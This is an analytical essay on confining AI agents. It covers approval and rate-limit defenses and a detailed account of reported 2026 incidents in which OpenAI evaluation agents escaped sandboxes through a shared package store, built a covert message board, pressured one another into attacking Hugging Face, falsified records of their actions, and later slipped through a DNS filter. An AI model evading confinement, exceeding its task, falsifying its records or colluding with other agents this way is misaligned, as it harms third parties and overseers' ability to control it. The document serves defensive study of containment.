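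Approval is more useful when the approver sees exactly what it will change. An agent's request might read "Please restore the access I need to finish the Hartwell summary". Software could instead generate a notice from the proposed change: "Give the office agent read access to the full contract until 17:00. The owner revoked this access on Monday." The agent's explanation can appear below, labeled as such. This prevents the agent from describing a large change as a small one, but the agent can still give a false reason. To check the reason, the approver has to contact the owner separately, such as by phone. Boots cites FBI guidance that recommends this for sensitive requests.

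The number of notices matters as much as their wording. Bucci and colleagues suggest that agents ask only when a situation is particularly risky or the user has planned for it. If the owner settles routine permissions in advance, fewer requests need careful reading.

A two-person rule requires two people to approve the same change, while a rate limit restricts how often an agent can ask. An agent can write a different message to everyone in a company within minutes, so at least one request can be likely to succeed even if each has only a small chance. If each request independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table assumes, for illustration, that a single approver wrongly agrees 5% of the time.

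| Who has to approve | One request | 3 requests | 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| Two people who decide independently | 0.25% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| Two people, where the second agrees half the time once the first has | 2.5% | 7% | 40% |

The last row shows how much less protection a two-person rule gives when the second person relies on the first. The two approvers should therefore not see each other's decision until both have made one. The same message may still persuade both, so it helps if one of them has different information, such as the record of why the owner revoked the access.

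A rate limit has to count all of an agent's requests for the same access, whoever receives them. Otherwise, an agent that the lawyer has refused can try the administrator next, and then the administrator's deputy. The agent's copies and subagents have to share the limit, or twenty of them could send one request each. Each approver should also see the earlier refusals. Both measures slow down legitimate work, so they are better suited to requests for revoked access or large payments than to everyday tasks.

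Of these measures, only cutting the connection between the two agents reliably stops a willing proxy with legitimate access. When the owner revokes the office agent's access to the contract, they can list everyone who still has access and block the agent's messages to them. The list also has to include anyone who would pass a message on. In a large company this may be nearly everyone, and blocking them all would prevent the agent from doing its other work.

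The owner can keep the agent useful by letting it send only fixed forms, such as a report that a task is finished, to people who could act for it. A form with no free text gives the agent little chance to persuade them. The owner still has to read the agent's summaries, which are free text, and any summary could include a good argument for restoring its access.

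## What happened when capable agents tested real confinement?

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI got around their restrictions in most of these ways at once, although nobody had asked them to escape. They were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. By mid-July, hundreds of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets.

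Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of agents' runs. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on the other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

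### One store behind two boundaries

Agents often have to install software. OpenAI did not want the sandboxes to download it straight from the internet, so it ran an internal package store, Artifactory, which fetched software from outside and handed out copies. Every agent could reach the store, and the store could reach the internet, so the agents' isolation from each other and from the internet depended on the same piece of ordinary software. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the store would also have had to be confined or trusted not to leak. It was not confined, and as Wijk and colleagues understand it, its makers had not designed it to stop users from communicating.

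The boundary between agents failed first. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding these notes the next day, and over time they added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credential for the store, so they could do this without breaking anything.

The notes were a storage channel, since one agent could change the store and another could read it. In July, agents began writing messages in folder names, which is close to Saltzer's example of signalling by creating files. But Lampson's sender and receiver work for the same supplier and can agree on a code beforehand. These agents had separate tasks and no prior agreement, so they wrote in abbreviated English that anyone looking in the store could have read.

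The boundary around the agents failed two weeks later. On 8 May an agent had tried and failed to make the store fetch material from the internet, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. The store acted as their deputy, using its own access to fetch from an address they supplied. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way when it wrote to a file that a user had named.

This match is only partial, because the compiler did what its programmers had told it to do, whereas the agents exploited errors in the store's code, some of which its maker didn't know about. Passing the store a capability for one approved package instead of an address would have prevented the confusion about whose access to use, but it would not have helped once agents could run their own commands inside the store, as they could by the end of June.

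### A repair that lasted 47 hours

Some OpenAI staff saw parts of this early. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The day before, agents had gained administrator access to the store and created a lasting account there.

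The store broke down under the agents' traffic late on 4 July. The next day responders found the intrusion, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store opened early on 6 July without the shared credential, and the flaws responders had found were blocked. Agents reached the internet through the store again just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after it reopened. By that afternoon they also had a new message board.

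| Boundary | When it failed | First action that closed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between agents | 12 May | OpenAI takes the store offline, 5 July | 54 days |
| Between agents and the internet | 26 May | The same | 40 days |
| Around the store's administration | 26 June | The same | 9 days |
| Between agents and the internet, after the rebuild | 8 July | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 11 days |
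| Between agents, after the rebuild | 8 July | OpenAI disables the folders used for messages, 20 July | 12 days |
| Around Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off access, 13 July | 2 days |

Nothing in OpenAI's account of the return on 8 July suggests that the revoked credentials still worked. The agents still needed to install packages, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the minimal permission for that was enough to create folders that other agents could read. A different flaw in the store gave them internet access. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, OpenAI had withdrawn permissions but left much of the agents' authority in place. The leaders who handled incidents did not yet know about the message board or why it mattered, so they had no reason to look for ways it might come back.

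Revocation also can't undo what a program has learned. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of using the store that way more obvious to it. That lesson was in the model's weights, which don't change when a store is taken offline.

Short-lived tokens help little if a service will issue long-lived ones to anybody. In the case of the rebuilt store, agents obtained one-year anonymous access tokens on 9 July.

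### From the message board to Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The credentials were bearer tokens, so any agent that read the post could use them. The first break-in followed on 11 July. Agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

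The agents relayed much of this traffic through the store, public web services and a container that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. On 12 July, one agent used the store to bring in a private file of 731 megabytes. At the Orange Book's "high" rate of 100 bits a second, the transfer would have taken almost two years. The agents did not need slow signals through timing or processor load because they had ordinary network connections.

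OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Among 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part.

The agents wanted a passing score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring system would read their records and disqualify them, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

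### How agents recruited each other

In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent refused after concluding that another agent's datasets were malicious.

One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their working budget left and talked them into experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. When an agent held back, a recruiter could press hard. One told an agent that it had nothing to lose and that its help would save hundreds of others, and ended with "please honor commit".

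That appeal closely resembles the reminder of an earlier agreement that made the agent in Boots's experiment more compliant. It suggests the effect isn't limited to small models and invented tasks. But there was no comparison group here, so nobody can tell how many agents would have agreed without the pressure. The recruiters also asked agents to risk a score, which is different from asking for access to something. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, so some may have treated a message on the board as an instruction and needed no persuading.

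The shared credential made all of this harder to trace, the problem Bucci and colleagues illustrated with the nightclub code. OpenAI removed the credential from new work in early July. By then agents were choosing names for themselves on the board, and those names gave investigators a better record of who did what than the access system did.

### Detection on 19 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI learned that its agents were involved only on 20 July, while investigating a separate intrusion into its own systems.

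The alert for that intrusion came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of a machine outside their container and created an administrator account.

Some of them got in with a key that earlier agents had left behind. The store signs its tokens with this secret key, so anyone who has it can make new tokens that the store will accept. Agents had stolen the key on 13 July, and material for using it remained in a part of the store that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found that material and made themselves an administrator token. The owner has to replace a stolen signing key, because cancelling individual tokens doesn't stop the thief from making more. The access outlasted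 the agents that first obtained it, but OpenAI did not know about the theft and so had not yet tried to revoke that access.

The clean-up resembled the repeated inventory an owner needs after an agent has created access for itself. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 of the store's repositories. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of that used the research model's family, but six days later it found one more version and shut that down too. Some agents had also set up triggers that sent information back to the board after the agents had stopped running.

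Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in about 7% of the records they examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different logs. Anderson's first requirement was that a monitor be tamper-proof. If a monitor relies on an agent's record of its actions, that record must be tamper-proof too.

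### Reduced safeguards and what training rewarded

OpenAI had removed some protections for these evaluations to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran without the usual instructions to stay within bounds, a second model to review risky actions, or the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's products. In later tests, OpenAI found that its product instructions and harness could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its newer monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

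OpenAI produced these preliminary results itself, after it knew what to look for. Even so, the incident is poor evidence of how often the released models would do the same. It is better evidence about the sandbox, which was supposed to contain the model even if it misbehaved.

OpenAI also blames training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, used it to change the time, and was rewarded. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was kept, copied it, and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common over one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such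 as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes. An agent that can report a task as impossible without penalty has less reason to look for a way around its limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. That seems right for agents that need some access to do their work, but the security failures were still avoidable. A dedicated message service with no route to the internet would have separated the two boundaries, and separate stores would have removed the board.

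### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI tightened its controls over the following weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and network controls meant to hold even if one service fails. OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Automated monitors would examine agents' actions and reasoning, and were meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they were to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the work it covered.

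On 20 September, an agent in a training run got onto the internet again. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), its task was to search an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's argument that the run was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

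The second assumption held. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. At the rate in the earlier examples, two calls a second, it could have made 18,000 calls in that time. The main delay in July had been in noticing the problem, whereas this time OpenAI noticed quickly but had no working way to act on the alert.

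OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The flaw was a familiar failure of complete mediation, which requires checking every route. The sandbox blocked web traffic but let some name lookups through.

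### Offline training and a 35-second halt

In October OpenAI cut off internet access during frontier training instead of continuing to try to filter it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" in which models train and take tests, with several layers of isolation around it. This is much closer to Lampson's total isolation than the package store was. The drawback is that a model that learns to search the web from a stored copy never practises on the real one.

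OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) likewise describes agents that exploited software flaws, entered restricted networks and developed methods of communicating. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences, which its models continue to test.

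In November, OpenAI added a faster way to stop research jobs. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and stops the job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An agent making two calls a second could make about 70 calls in 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and staff then took their full 30 minutes to decide, the agent could make about 7,270 calls before it stopped. The automatic stop doesn't wait for a decision, but this kind of mechanism failed in September, so its value depends on regular tests under realistic conditions. Halting a model also doesn't revoke its access, so a copied credential, a lasting account or a trigger on another machine keeps working.

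### How far these failures apply to stronger confinement

The July incident provides little evidence about confinement built to the older standards, because the sandboxes did not meet them. They shared an unconfined service that, like GCOS III as Anderson described it in 1972, had too much code for anyone to analyse completely. If anything, the incident supports Lampson's rules, because the agents got out through a service those rules would have excluded or required the owner to trust.

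The October tests are stronger evidence because OpenAI had designed those boundaries, after two public failures, to hold against capable models, and its models still found ways through. It is therefore unsafe to assume that an ordinary virtual machine will contain a frontier model just because no person has broken out of it. But virtual machines on commercial hardware depend on a great deal of code that nobody has proved correct, and OpenAI's accounts describe no test against a kernel with proofs like seL4's. Such a test would be hard to arrange for frontier training, which needs thousands of processors working together, because seL4's information-flow proof assumes one processor and a fixed schedule.

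Repeated attacks by strong models are a good way to find flaws, but finding none is weak evidence that none remain, because the next model may be better at looking. Anderson made the same point about human testers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after the September escape, argues that a company should be required to write a structured, evidence-based argument for safety before it continues any frontier training run of this kind. Reviewers could then at least challenge assumptions such as "the model can't reach the internet", although the September run already had such an argument and one of its assumptions was false.

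Wijk and colleagues note that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also reportedly improvised message boards, and cite a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. OpenAI researchers told them that the company's models had been inclined to create such boards since at least May.

Nobody can tell from these cases how often confinement fails. Companies investigate and publish when an agent gets out of its sandbox, so cases where confinement held produce no incident reports. Escapes that nobody noticed are also missing, and the Hugging Face attack might have gone unnoticed for longer if Hugging Face had not found it first.
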